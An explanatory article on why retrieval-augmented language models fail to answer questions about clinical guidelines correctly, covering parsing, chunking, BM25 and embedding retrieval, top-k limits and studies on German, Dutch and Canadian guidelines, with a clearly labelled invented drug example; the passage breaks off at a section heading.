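# Why retrieved passages can fail to help a language model answer questions about clinical guidelines

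## How passages from a guideline reach a language model

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies to prompts. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), other software searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt before the model answers. Developers of medical software often use RAG with clinical guidelines, in which professional societies and public bodies set out how to diagnose and treat a condition.

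Clinical guidelines are long. Those of the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) average about 9,600 words, according to *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025). Publishers also revise their guidelines every few years, so a model's knowledge from training is often out of date, as *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) points out for the guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology. Retrieval can give the model the current text, and a reader can then check the answer against that text.

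Zhao, Miao and colleagues caution at the start of *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented...*, a review of ways to test such systems, that adding text to a prompt does not ensure that the text is relevant or that the answer follows from it. Errors can arise in six ways between the published guideline and the answer. Software can garble the text when extracting it from the file. The search can miss the right passage. The search can find only part of the answer. A length limit can cut text off. The model can fail to use content that is in its prompt. Finally, the model can follow a passage that does not apply to the patient, such as one written for another age group or taken from an older edition.

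### What a guideline contains

The core of a guideline is a set of recommendations, each an instruction about what to do for some group of patients. Most carry a grade. Under GRADE, an internationally used grading system, the panel rates its certainty in the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low and separately labels the recommendation strong or conditional, as *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* explains. American cardiologists use a finer scale. *2026 Methodology Manual and Policies of the ACC/AHA Joint Committee* (Otto, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sets out five classes of recommendation, from class 1 (benefit far above risk) to class 3 for harm, and five levels of evidence, from A, which normally requires high-quality randomised trials, down to expert opinion. NICE indicates strength through the verb. According to its *Interpreting the evidence and writing the guideline*,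 "offer" signals a strong recommendation and "consider" a weak one, so a paraphrase that replaces one with the other changes the advice.

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that a full guideline covers several patient subgroups, levels of severity and lines of therapy. Which recommendation applies to a patient often depends on a number, such as a blood pressure, a valve area or a measure of kidney function. Much of this information is in tables, where a value can't be interpreted without its row and column headings.

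The information a clinician needs for one decision may be spread across several parts of a guideline, partly by design. In the American cardiology format, each topic has a table of recommendations, a synopsis of at most 200 words, up to 200 words of supportive text for each recommendation, and sometimes diagrams and further tables. Otto and colleagues tell writers not to restate the recommendation or its grade in the supportive text. This keeps the document short for someone who reads the whole page, but a paragraph of supportive text on its own can explain an action without stating what the action is.

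NICE asks for one action per recommendation and links to its other guidelines instead of repeating them. It usually leaves out doses, monitoring, adverse effects and contraindications because the British National Formulary (BNF), a reference work on medicines, covers them. But guidelines on antimicrobial drugs may include prescribing tables, and NICE includes prescribing details where a recommendation would make no sense without them. NICE expects prescribers to look up the omitted details in the BNF or the manufacturer's product summary, so a search confined to NICE guidelines cannot find them.

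Guidelines are also revised. The joint committee of the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association reviews its roughly 20 guideline topics at least twice a year to decide which to revise next. It is moving towards "living" guidelines, in which single recommendations change as evidence arrives. Old versions remain on websites and hard disks after a revision, and the new versions repeat much of the old wording.

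The following example is invented, including the drug, belmorast. Four sections of a guideline mention it or bear on it:

- Section 4.2, on treating adults: offer belmorast 10 mg twice a day to adults with moderate or severe disease.
- Section 5.1, on young people: offer belmorast 5 mg twice a day to people aged 12 to 17.
- Section 7.3, on kidney disease, a table of reduced doses: the row for belmorast has 5 mg once a day in the column headed "eGFR below 30". (The eGFR, or estimated glomerular filtration rate, measures how well the kidneys filter blood.)
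- Section 9.1, on monitoring: measure serum potassium one week after starting treatment and after every change of dose.

A doctor asks what dose of belmorast a 70-year-old woman with moderate disease and an eGFR of 25 should take, and which blood tests she needs afterwards. The right answer is 5 mg once a day, instead of the usual 10 mg twice a day, with a potassium test after one week. Answering correctly requires combining sections 4.2, 7.3 and 9.1 of the guideline.

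### From the file to stored passages

*Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) divides a RAG system into an index process, which usually runs before anyone asks a question, and a query process, which runs for each question. Indexing starts with extracting the text from the guideline's file.

Many guidelines circulate as PDFs. A PDF records where characters sit on a page, but often not which sentence or table cell they belong to, so a program called a parser has to work that out. On a two-column page, a poor parser reads across both columns and joins unrelated half-sentences. Tables are harder to parse. According to the *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), current parsing models put cells in the wrong place when a table has merged cells or headings that span several columns, and they often drop rows from long tables.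 *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a parser test from the software company LlamaIndex, counts swapped column headers and a flipped negation among the critical errors because the result can mislead a reader while looking normal. One of its test cases inserts a decimal point, turning 35 into 3.5.

Information is first lost when the parser garbles the text, and later steps cannot restore it because the retrieval software and the model receive only the parser's output. If the parser shifts the belmorast row one column to the left, the reduced dose may appear under "eGFR 30 to 59". The table then gives no reduced dose for the woman with an eGFR of 25 and gives one for patients with better kidney function, who do not need it. Some developers avoid the problem by not relying on a parser for the difficult parts. Masimov and colleagues encoded tables, figures and boxes by hand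 and checked them side by side against the PDF. Lewis and colleagues obtained NICE's guidelines as XML, a structured format, and converted them to plain text with the headings, lists and tables still marked.

Next the software splits the text into passages, which it stores and retrieves as units (many papers call them chunks or snippets). Lewis and colleagues first cut the text at the main headings. They then divided any piece longer than 600 tokens (the words or parts of words that models process) at a subheading or paragraph break, with a 50-token overlap between neighbours, and merged pieces shorter than 200 tokens with the text next to them. Masimov and colleagues built two versions of the same collection. One kept each table whole and had 525 passages. The other split recommendation tables into single recommendations, each with its class and level of evidence, and had 1,035.

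No passage size suits every question. A long passage surrounds the needed sentence with unneeded text, which weakens its match to the question and is also passed to the model. A short passage may match very well but lack the condition under which it applies. Suppose the splitter stores each row of table 7.3 separately, without the column headings. One passage would then read "belmorast, 5 mg once a day", with no indication that this dose applies only below an eGFR of 30. The text is correct, but a model that applied it to a patient with healthy kidneys would give a quarter of the proper daily dose.

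The index stores each passage with whatever the search method needs and usually some labels, such as the guideline's name and section. The labels should also include the year and edition. Without them, the software has little to distinguish last decade's belmorast dose from this year's, because the two passages have nearly the same wording.

### Ranking and selection

When a user asks a question, a component called the retriever scores and ranks the stored passages by how well they match the question. It can compare words or meanings, and many systems do both.

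BM25 is the standard formula for comparing words. For a question *q* with words *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, the score of a passage *p* is

$$\text{score}(p,q)=\sum_i \text{IDF}(t_i)\cdot\frac{f(t_i,p)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t_i,p)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|p|}{L}\right)}$$

where *f* counts how often the word occurs in the passage, |*p*| is the passage's length and *L* the average length in the collection. The setting *k*₁ governs how quickly repetitions of a word stop adding to the score, and *b* how far long passages lose points for their length. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. With *N* passages in all, of which *n*(*t*) contain the word,

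$$\text{IDF}(t)=\log\left(\frac{N-n(t)+0.5}{n(t)+0.5}+1\right)$$

A word that occurs once in a passage of average length adds exactly its IDF to the passage's score. If the invented guideline has 400 passages, with "belmorast" in three of them and "dose" in 120, then "belmorast" is worth about 4.7 points and "dose" about 1.2, using natural logarithms. Sections 4.2, 5.1 and 7.3 all name the drug, so each gains 4.7 points. The monitoring rule in section 9.1 never names it, because the committee wrote one rule for the whole treatment. The rule shares only the word "dose" with the question, as do more than a hundred other passages, so it ranks far down the list.

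Comparing meanings requires embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically one to three thousand of them, that a separate neural network computes from a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The retriever treats the lists as vectors, computes one for the question with the same network, and measures the angle between question and passage by cosine similarity:

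$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Many systems scale every vector to length 1, so the formula reduces to its numerator, the dot product. In a two-dimensional example, a question at (0.8, 0.6) and the adult dose passage at (0.96, 0.28) have a similarity of 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.94. The monitoring rule, at (0.28, 0.96), scores 0.80. An embedding can connect "blood tests" with "serum potassium", which BM25 cannot do. But the doctor's two-part question gets a single vector, so a passage that answers only the smaller part tends to match less well than one on the main subject.

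Neither score measures whether a passage applies to the patient. The recommendation for people aged 12 to 17 has almost the same wording as the one for adults, so it will rank high for any question about the dose of belmorast, whatever the patient's age.

Lewis and colleagues combined the two rankings using weighted reciprocal rank fusion. Each ranking adds *w*/(*c* + rank) to a passage's total, where *w* is the weight of that ranking and *c* is a constant that controls how much the top places count. With *c* = 60 and equal weights of 1, the passage on young people, third in both lists, gets 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.032. The monitoring rule, fourth by embeddings and fortieth by BM25, gets 1/64 + 1/100 = 0.026. Passages that did moderately well in both lists overtake it, and in this example it comes tenth.

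Some systems then rerank the top-ranked passages with a slower model that reads the question and passage together instead of comparing two vectors computed separately. Reranking can move up a passage that the first search placed too low, but only if that passage was among those sent to the slower model.

Finally, the system passes only the *k* highest-ranked passages to the model, a rule known as top-*k*. With *k* = 3, the model receives sections 4.2, 5.1 and 7.3 for the doctor's question but not the monitoring rule, so it lacks part of the answer. This is harder to notice than finding nothing, because the retrieved passages are about the right drug and look sufficient. If the table of kidney doses had ranked tenth, the model would have received the standard dose with no sign that an exception existed.

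### The prompt and the answer

The software now assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer. In the system of Lewis and colleagues, it consists of instructions, the question and the retrieved passages. Under the instructions, the model must use only the supplied guideline text and reply with a fixed sentence if none of it is relevant. These instructions help prevent invented answers, but they do little for the doctor's question with *k* = 3, because the context contains relevant text and the model has no direct way to detect that section 9.1 exists.

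Every model has a context window, the most text it can process at once, and many systems set tighter limits to save time and money. Dropping text that exceeds a limit is called truncation. *MedGuideX* (2026) includes a comparison system that gives the model three guideline passages, each cut to 700 characters, or roughly a hundred words. At that limit, a 200-word paragraph of American supportive text would lose close to half its length. If table 7.3 were a single passage and belmorast were near the bottom, the retriever would find the right table, but the model would not receive the belmorast row.

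A developer can also skip the selection and put the whole guideline into the prompt. This full-document prompting is possible because some context windows now hold a million tokens, and it removes the risk that the search misses something. But nearly everything in the prompt is then a distractor, which is text not needed for the answer and often on a closely related subject. Top-*k* selection also lets in distractors, such as Section 5.1 here, but fewer of them.

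The model then reads the context and writes an answer. Even with all three needed passages in the prompt, it may give the reduced dose and omit the potassium test. Barnett and colleagues identify two failure points at this stage. The model may fail to extract the answer, typically when the context contains noise or contradictory text, or it may give an answer that is correct but incomplete.

The model may also use a passage it should have set aside. It can copy the dose of 5 mg twice a day from the section on young people, which is double the right daily amount. Or it can copy 10 mg twice a day from section 4.2, which is relevant to the question but gives four times the right amount. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a set of measures for diagnosing RAG systems, counts such errors separately according to whether the wrong claim came from an irrelevant or a relevant passage. In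 a guideline, the relevant passage may be the more dangerous source, because a general rule and its exception are both on topic and only the patient's details determine which applies.

### Recall and precision

Two fractions describe how much got through, and each has one version for the search and another for the answer. For the search they are

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{needed passages retrieved}}{\text{all needed passages}}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\text{needed passages retrieved}}{\text{all passages retrieved}}$$

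Answering the doctor's question requires three passages. With *k* = 3, the retriever returns two of them and the passage on young people, so recall and precision are both 2/3. With *k* = 10, it also returns the monitoring rule. Recall rises to 1, but precision falls to 3/10, and the model must pick out the three relevant passages from ten.

For the answer, the unit is the claim, a single checkable statement:

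$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{needed claims in the answer}}{\text{all needed claims}}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct claims in the answer}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

An answer that gives 5 mg once a day instead of the usual 10 mg twice a day, but leaves out the potassium test, makes two claims. Both are correct, so its precision is 1. Its recall is 2/3 because it is missing one of the three claims a complete answer would make.

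Published figures under these names are not always comparable. Lewis and colleagues pair each test question with one correct passage, and their Recall@*k* is the share of questions for which that passage appears among the first *k*. A retriever that found only section 4.2 could therefore get a perfect score on the belmorast question. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) instead use "must-have statements", the facts that an adequate answer has to include. Their Coverage@*k* is the share of these facts that at least one of the first *k* passages supports. This suits guidelines better because the score falls if the passages omit a required exception. They also calculate precision, the share of the passages cited by a model that were relevant, and recall, the share of relevant passages that it cited.

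An answer can be supported by a retrieved passage and still be wrong. Ru and colleagues call an answer faithful to the extent that the retrieved text backs its claims, so a reply that wrongly copies the dose for 12-year-olds is still entirely faithful. Their measure of context utilization is more useful for finding where needed information was lost. It is the share of the needed claims in the retrieved passages that reach the answer. Suppose the reply omits the potassium test. With *k* = 3, the passages contained two needed claims and the model used both, so utilization is 1 and the search failed to retrieve the test. With *k* = 10, the passages contained all three and the model used two, so utilization is 2/3 and the model left the test out. Experimenters can also separate retrieval errors from model errors by giving the model the correct source directly, known as an oracle condition, because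 the retriever can't have caused any errors that remain.

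## German stroke and carotid guidelines: retrieval of the wrong or damaged passage

A study from University Hospital Düsseldorf, *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Vach, Gliem and colleagues, 2025), traced a medical RAG system's wrong answers to the step that caused them. The study used two German guidelines. One covers the acute treatment of ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. The other covers carotid stenosis, a narrowing of the neck arteries that supply the brain. Software split the stroke guideline into 280 passages and the carotid guideline into 490, for a total of 770. For each question, OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-large ranked the passages, and the system passed the top five to a language model.

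A neuroradiologist and a radiologist wrote 85 questions about care under the two guidelines. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 405B, Mixtral 8×22B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) answered them with retrieval, and GPT-4o-mini also answered without it. The same neuroradiologist and a neurologist rated the answers without knowing which model had written them, and settled disagreements by discussion. A "correct" answer had no error that would affect care. An "inaccurate" answer was incomplete or had minor faults that might confuse a reader but would not lead to harm. A "wrong" answer missed the question, stated something false, left out something critical or gave potentially dangerous advice.

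With retrieval, GPT-4o-mini's share of correct answers rose from 20.0% to 57.6%, and its share of wrong answers fell from 32.9% to 15.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 70.6% correct and 10.6% wrong, though the differences among the four models with retrieval were not statistically significant. Only GPT-4o-mini was also tested without retrieval, so the study does not show how much the stronger models gained. It also covered only two guidelines, which limits how widely its findings apply. In *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki tested models with and without retrieval on 130 questions about 13 neurology guidelines and reported substantial variability in the results.

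Vach and colleagues give a maximum of 1,024 characters for each Düsseldorf passage and about 4,000 tokens for five passages together. The character limit cannot be right, because five passages of that size contain at most 5,120 characters, which in German is roughly 1,300 to 1,700 tokens. The paper probably gives the limit in characters when it was set in tokens. The splitting tool's size setting counts tokens, according to its reference page, LlamaIndex's *Sentence splitter*, and the default in an earlier version was 1,024, according to LlamaIndex's *SentenceSplitter*. Five passages of up to 1,024 tokens would be consistent with a total of about 4,000. The passages were therefore probably three to four times as long as the paper states, long enough to hold several recommendations.

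### The 50 wrong answers

One author went back through every wrong answer that a model had given with retrieval, 50 in all, and assigned each a cause.

| Model | Correct | Inaccurate | Wrong | Wrong because of retrieval | Wrong because of reasoning | Wrong because of question phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no retrieval | 17 | 40 | 28 | not audited | not audited | not audited |
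| GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 23 | 13 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 55 | 17 | 13 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 48 | 22 | 15 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 16 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

The author attributed 40 of the 50 errors to retrieval, because the passages lacked information that directly addressed the question. In another eight, the passages were adequate but the model misused them. In one of these, the model misread the age thresholds for hemicraniectomy, an operation that removes part of the skull to relieve pressure on a swollen brain. The last two errors came from vague questions. One of them, "In which cases is dual platelet inhibition advisable?", did not specify a clinical situation for combining two anti-clotting drugs.

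The 80% figure for retrieval is less reliable than it looks. All four models received the same five passages for a given question, so one failed search could produce four wrong answers, and the 40 errors may come from as few as 11 questions. A failed search also did not always lead to a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 made 11 retrieval errors, but Claude gave only nine wrong answers in total, so Claude avoided a wrong answer on at least two of those 11 questions with the same passages.

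The audit also left out the 78 inaccurate answers. That category includes incomplete answers, so a model that had the right passage but omitted part of it would often be counted there. Reasoning errors could well be more common in that category than among the wrong answers. Nobody repeated the sorting independently, and no oracle condition tested whether the models would have answered correctly if given the right passage.

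Vach and colleagues name three main retrieval faults, without counting them separately: passages that were not specific enough, unreadable tables, and information in fragments.

### The right subject and the wrong passage

Their example of insufficient specificity is a confusion between two treatments for carotid stenosis. In endarterectomy, a surgeon opens the artery and removes the deposit that narrows it. In stenting, a doctor threads a thin tube through the blood vessels and leaves a mesh cylinder to hold the artery open. Because both treat the same disease, passages about them share many terms, such as the degree of narrowing and the risk of stroke. A stenting passage can therefore rank high for a question about surgery, and a model that relies on it gives advice about stenting instead.

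Fuller examples come from a joint project at Delft University of Technology on the guidelines of the Nederlands Huisartsen Genootschap (NHG), the Dutch college of general practitioners. Five bachelor's students published theses from the project in June 2026. *Benchmarking Open-Source vs. Closed-Source LLMs for Dutch Medical Guidelines* (Tageldin, 2026) describes the system, which holds 2,516 passages from ten guidelines and retrieves at most five passages per question, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

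*Failure analysis of RAG in healthcare* (Apawti, 2026) includes the retrieved text for several failures. In one, a 67-year-old man with flu-like symptoms has become short of breath and confused, and the question is what the doctor should tell him about contacting the practice again. All five retrieved passages discuss influenza or its complications, but none covers when a patient should call back.

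In another case, the missing passage led to an answer that contradicted the guideline. The question was which criteria matter when deciding whether to propose renal replacement therapy (dialysis or a kidney transplant). According to the guideline, other illnesses are a criterion but age is not. The passage with this rule was very long and also covered palliative care and death rates on dialysis. Apawti thinks this mixture weakened its match to the question. The system instead retrieved a passage on the general management of chronic kidney disease, which lists age among the factors to consider, and the model then named age as a criterion. The automatic grader marked that claim as supported because the retrieved text mentioned age.

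Apawti's overall figures are weaker evidence than these examples. The thesis reports missed retrieval for 31% of questions about patient cases (61 questions) and 10% of factual questions (19), where "missed" means that the passages contained less than 80% of the claims in the reference answer. Apawti suggests the rates differ because patient cases describe symptoms and circumstances, while guideline passages are organised around diagnoses and treatments. That is plausible, but the figures depend on labels that were all assigned by a language model, with little human checking. At least one published label looks wrong. The grader faulted an answer for calling an active foot ulcer a contraindication to a group of diabetes and heart drugs, because the guideline supposedly treats it as only a relative one. The retrieved text lists an active ulcer as a contraindication and uses "relative" for a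 past ulcer.

Two other theses from the project give further reason not to quote the 31% as a general failure rate for guideline systems. Straathof (2026), in *Generating and Evaluating an Automated Dutch Clinical QA Benchmark*, compared two automatic grading tools with a general practitioner. RAGAS missed dangerous errors, such as recommending a treatment that was already failing, and RAGChecker marked down safe paraphrases. Tageldin found that all six models tested scored higher on patient cases than on factual questions, the reverse of what Apawti's retrieval figures would suggest.

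When the search fails, the answer depends on what the model learned in training and on its instructions. In Tageldin's test, no passage reached the 0.7 threshold for a question about check-ups after diabetes in pregnancy. GPT-5.5 still gave the guideline's interval, once a year for the first five years, while GLM-5.1 gave a wrong one. Bindt (2026), in *Creating a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Pipeline*, tried four questions for which the context was empty or irrelevant. The model answered all four from its training when it had no special instructions, and refused all four when told to refuse if the passages lacked the facts. The test is tiny, but the instruction clearly matters, because a refusal shows the doctor that the search failed, which an answer from training can hide.

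### Damaged tables and scattered information

Tables become unreadable when software extracts the text from the PDF, so a better ranking method cannot repair them, although Vach and colleagues count this problem under retrieval. *Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support* (Chen, Cui and Cao, 2026) describes a system for eye medicine that avoids this damage by retrieving images of whole guideline pages, which keeps tables and flowcharts intact. The answering model then has to read the table from the image.

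Fragmented information causes trouble when the five retrieved passages cannot hold every piece of the answer. The children's concussion guideline in the next section has this problem on a larger scale. In one of Apawti's examples, a 46-year-old woman has bruised her wrist and asks which painkiller is preferred. Four of the five retrieved passages are the same sentence, which the wrist guideline repeats in several sections, leaving room for only one other passage. The sentence advises paracetamol or an anti-inflammatory drug and refers to the separate NHG guideline on pain for the details.

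The pain guideline was not among the ten in the collection, so no search of the collection could have found the dose. The model still gave a dose of 1,000 mg of paracetamol up to four times a day. Apawti considers this medically correct but counts it as fabricated because nothing in the retrieved passages supports it. A doctor would have to check it against another source.

### Keyword search against embeddings

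Vach and colleagues found that retrieval was the main cause of wrong answers, so they compared five retrievers. They drew 384 passages at random and had Llama 3.1 write a question for each that the passage could answer. A retriever succeeded if its first five results included the original passage.

| Retriever | Original passage in the top five |
|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 82.0% |
| bge-m3 | 78.4% |
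| text-embedding-3-large (used in the answer test) | 74.7% |
| text-embedding-3-small | 70.1% |
| distiluse-base-multilingual-cased-v1 | 34.1% |

BM25's lead over the two best embedding models was not statistically significant. The choice among embedding models mattered far more, since the best outperformed the worst by 44 percentage points. Vach and colleagues did not generate answers from the passages BM25 retrieved, so it is unknown whether switching to it would have prevented any of the 40 retrieval errors.

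Keyword search can do well on medical text because a rare word in the question, such as "hemicraniectomy", leads BM25 almost directly to the right passage. Vach and colleagues suggest that embedding models handle such words poorly because many are missing from the models' vocabulary.

The design of the test probably helped BM25 too, because a model that writes a question from a passage tends to reuse the passage's words. Mikkelsen's *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* shows how much shared wording can help BM25, though it used clinical notes and case reports instead of guidelines. When the query was the opening sentences of a published case report, BM25 had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.999. This measure is 1 if the correct document always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

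Copied wording only partly explains BM25's results on the case reports, since BM25 still scored 0.980 when GPT-4o wrote the queries from extracted details without seeing the text. Its performance also depended on the type of document. With short keyword queries, BM25 beat the best embedding model on case reports (0.881 to 0.569) but lost to it on dictated medical notes (0.694 to 0.768).

Keyword search fails when the user and the guideline use different words for the same thing, a problem called vocabulary mismatch. If a question uses "heart attack" and the passage uses "myocardial infarction", BM25 adds nothing to the passage's score for that term. Bindt tested this with three versions of each question. In one example, translated here, the first version uses the guideline's own terms to ask about "the physical examination at the 1st consultation for asthma in adults". The second uses synonyms,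 such as "physical evaluation" and "first visit". The third describes an older patient's first visit for suspected asthma and asks what to examine.

Embedding search beat BM25 on all three versions, even the one that used the guideline's own words. This is the opposite of the Düsseldorf ranking, but Bindt used a different embedding model, Google's gemini-embedding-2, on different guidelines in another language. Neither result shows which method is better in general.

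A combination of the two rankings did best in Bindt's test once it could return enough passages. It found 86% of the needed passages when it returned 26 and all of them when it returned 44. Bindt chose these limits using the same questions that produced the scores, so the results are probably optimistic. Even these limits are far above the five passages that the other Delft experiments passed to the model.

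Embedding search can also fail because of how a question is worded. Tageldin searched with the full question "When should splint treatment for carpal tunnel syndrome be stopped?" and got passages about uncertain evidence instead of the criteria for stopping. Tageldin attributes this to the everyday phrasing around the medical terms. For the patient cases, the system searched with a condensed query of mostly keywords, which found the right passage in Tageldin's example of an overweight patient with asthma.

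### Test questions written from a single passage

The 82.0% for BM25 comes from an easier task than answering many clinical questions, because Llama 3.1 wrote each of the 384 questions so that one passage would answer it. The Delft questions have the same limitation. In *Automated Benchmark Construction for Factual Question Answering over NHG Guidelines*, Bakker (2026) had a model write three candidate questions per passage for the 192 factual ones. A filter then favoured candidates whose answer a model could reproduce from that passage alone. Straathof also generated the patient cases from single passages.

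This method cannot test whether a system can answer questions that need several passages, because it does not produce such questions. It might turn section 4.2 of the invented belmorast guideline into the question "What is the dose for adults with moderate disease?" A retriever that returns section 4.2 gets a full score. The test would never include the doctor's question about the 70-year-old woman, which requires three sections.

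A rough calculation shows how much this can hide. Suppose a retriever finds any one needed passage 82% of the time, and that its successes are independent. The chance that it finds all three is

$$0.82^3 \approx 0.55$$

The true figure could be worse, because real searches are not independent in this way. The passages compete for the same five places, and some, like the belmorast monitoring rule, are much harder to find than others.

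Single-passage scoring can also record a failure when the retriever returns a different passage with the same content, even though that passage gives the model the information to answer the question. Guidelines repeat content often enough for this to matter, as the wrist guideline shows.

The 85 questions by the Düsseldorf specialists were not generated from single passages, so answering some of them may require several. Vach and colleagues did not measure recall for these questions. Measuring it would require someone to list, for each question, every recommendation that a complete answer must contain.

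## A children's concussion guideline: answers spread over many recommendations

When a complete answer draws on many recommendations, a system that passes on only a few will leave out part of that answer, however well it ranks them. Issaoui, Dawson and colleagues measured this loss in *The Selection Bottleneck Versus Attention Diffusion*, a pilot study published in August 2026. They used the Living Guideline for Pediatric Concussion Care, a web-based Canadian guideline. The site's *Guideline Overview* lists sixty recommendations, plus sub-recommendations, in 14 domains. That count may be out of date, because Dawson (2024), one of the guideline's developers, gives more than 76 in the slides *Living Guideline for Pediatric Concussion Care*.

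The following question is not from the study, but it shows how the guideline spreads out an answer. A doctor asks what to do for a 13-year-old who still has headaches ten days after a concussion. The page *Medical Follow-up and Management of Prolonged Symptoms* has six recommendations that apply, and at least two more are elsewhere:

- 3.1: repeat the medical assessment one to two weeks after the injury.
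- 3.2: explain sleep habits, activity, screen time and working with the school.
- 3.3: encourage low-risk physical and mental activity as soon as the patient tolerates it.
- 3.4: refer patients at elevated risk of a slow recovery to a specialist team.
- 3.5: refer the others if symptoms have not resolved by two to four weeks.
- 3.6: start treating specific symptoms while the patient waits for the referral.
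- 2.1b, on the first assessment: look for factors that delay recovery and calculate a risk score.
- 6.5, in the guideline's headache section: reassess if headaches persist, and immediately if the patient gets worse.

A system that passes on three recommendations can give the model at most three of these eight.

### The full guideline against three or five recommendations

Issaoui and colleagues took 52 clinical questions from the archive of a chatbot they had been developing for the guideline. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answer each question once with the whole guideline as context, once with the top three recommendations and once with the top five, keeping the prompt and settings the same. They prompted the model to use only the supplied text and to list the identifiers of the recommendations it relied on.

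The retriever stored each recommendation as one passage, so no recommendation was split. It scored passages by keyword search and by embeddings, rescaled both scores to between 0 and 1, and averaged them. Issaoui and colleagues left the retriever untuned to represent a standard setup.

They then compared the identifiers in each answer with a reference set of needed recommendations. Recall here is the share of needed recommendations that the answer cited, and precision is the share of cited recommendations that were needed. Both are averaged over questions, with each question counting equally.

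| Context supplied | Recall | Precision | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full guideline | 1.000 | 1.000 | 45 s |
| Top 3 recommendations | 0.360 | 1.000 | 25 s |
| Top 5 recommendations | 0.473 | 0.789 | 25 s |

When the model was given three recommendations, everything it cited was relevant, but it cited only about a third of what the reference sets required. Adding two more recommendations raised recall by 11 percentage points but lowered precision by 21, because the model sometimes cited passages that were not in the reference set. No answer cited an identifier that does not exist in the guideline.

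Issaoui and colleagues call the cause a selection bottleneck. Once the retriever has excluded a recommendation, the model cannot recover it by reading the remaining text more carefully. Full-document prompting does not exclude any text, so an omission there would be the model's failure to use what it received. That risk grows with the length of the prompt, and the experiments on long prompts measure it directly. In this test, the model made no omissions when given the full guideline.

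It took 20 seconds longer. The study timed only the whole exchange, so the delay may come partly from writing longer answers with more citations, as well as from reading more text.

### The most that *k* recommendations can cover

The limit follows from counting. Suppose a complete answer needs *n* recommendations and the retriever supplies *k*. Even if every one of the *k* is needed, the model has at most *k* of the *n*, and never more than all of them, so

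$$\text{recall}\le\frac{\min(k,n)}{n}$$

When *n* is larger than *k*, the ceiling is simply *k*/*n*. The table gives its value for a perfect retriever.

| Recommendations needed | Ceiling with *k* = 3 | Ceiling with *k* = 5 | Ceiling with *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

The limit assumes that the model cites only recommendations it was given. Some recommendations mention others by number, so a model could in principle cite one it was not given.

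If every question in the study had needed eight recommendations, a perfect retriever would have reached a recall of 0.375 with *k* = 3, barely above the untuned retriever's 0.360. The number eight is hypothetical, because Issaoui and colleagues do not report how many recommendations each question needed.

The published scores do allow a rough estimate. Suppose the model cited every recommendation it was given. The number of correct citations per question is then *k* times precision, and dividing by recall gives the size of the reference set:

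$$n\approx\frac{k\times\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}\qquad\frac{3\times1.000}{0.360}\approx8.3\qquad\frac{5\times0.789}{0.473}\approx8.3$$

The two rows of results give the same figure, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it. If it holds, the retriever made no mistakes at *k* = 3, and the whole loss came from retrieving only three passages. Better embeddings or a reranker could not have raised recall at *k* = 3, but at *k* = 5 they could have raised it from 0.473 to about 0.6.

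### How the reference sets were built

Issaoui and colleagues retrospectively identified the recommendations needed to answer each question, using the chatbot's archive, which held an earlier answer to each one and a clinician's comments on that answer. They started with the recommendations cited in the archived answer, removed those the clinician had called inapplicable, and added those the clinician had called missing. Two clinicians who had helped develop the guideline reviewed the answers, but each reviewed different questions, so their agreement could not be measured.

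This method favours whichever system wrote the archived answers. Each set consists of the recommendations that system cited, minus any the reviewer objected to and plus any the reviewer noticed were missing. Issaoui and colleagues acknowledge that the sets may partly reflect the archived answers, but do not identify which versions of the chatbot wrote those answers. If most of those versions were given the whole guideline, a new run that is also given it would tend to repeat their citations and score well for doing so.

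The perfect score for full-document prompting is a reason to suspect something of the kind. If one answer had missed one recommendation out of eight, average recall would have been 0.998, so a score of 1.000 on both measures means that GPT-5.2 reproduced essentially every reference set exactly. Two specialists choosing from sixty or more recommendations would be unlikely to agree that well.

The low recall of the top-*k* runs is more believable, since it follows from the ceiling whenever answers need more than a few recommendations. How low recall really was is less certain, because reviewers may have kept marginal citations, which would make the sets too large and retrieval look worse than it was. If each question really needed only five recommendations, five well-chosen passages could have covered them all.

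The study also scored lists of identifiers rather than advice. No clinician graded the 156 new answers, so it is unknown how many omissions would have affected a patient. The study tested only one model, on one guideline that fits easily into a prompt.

### Supplying more passages

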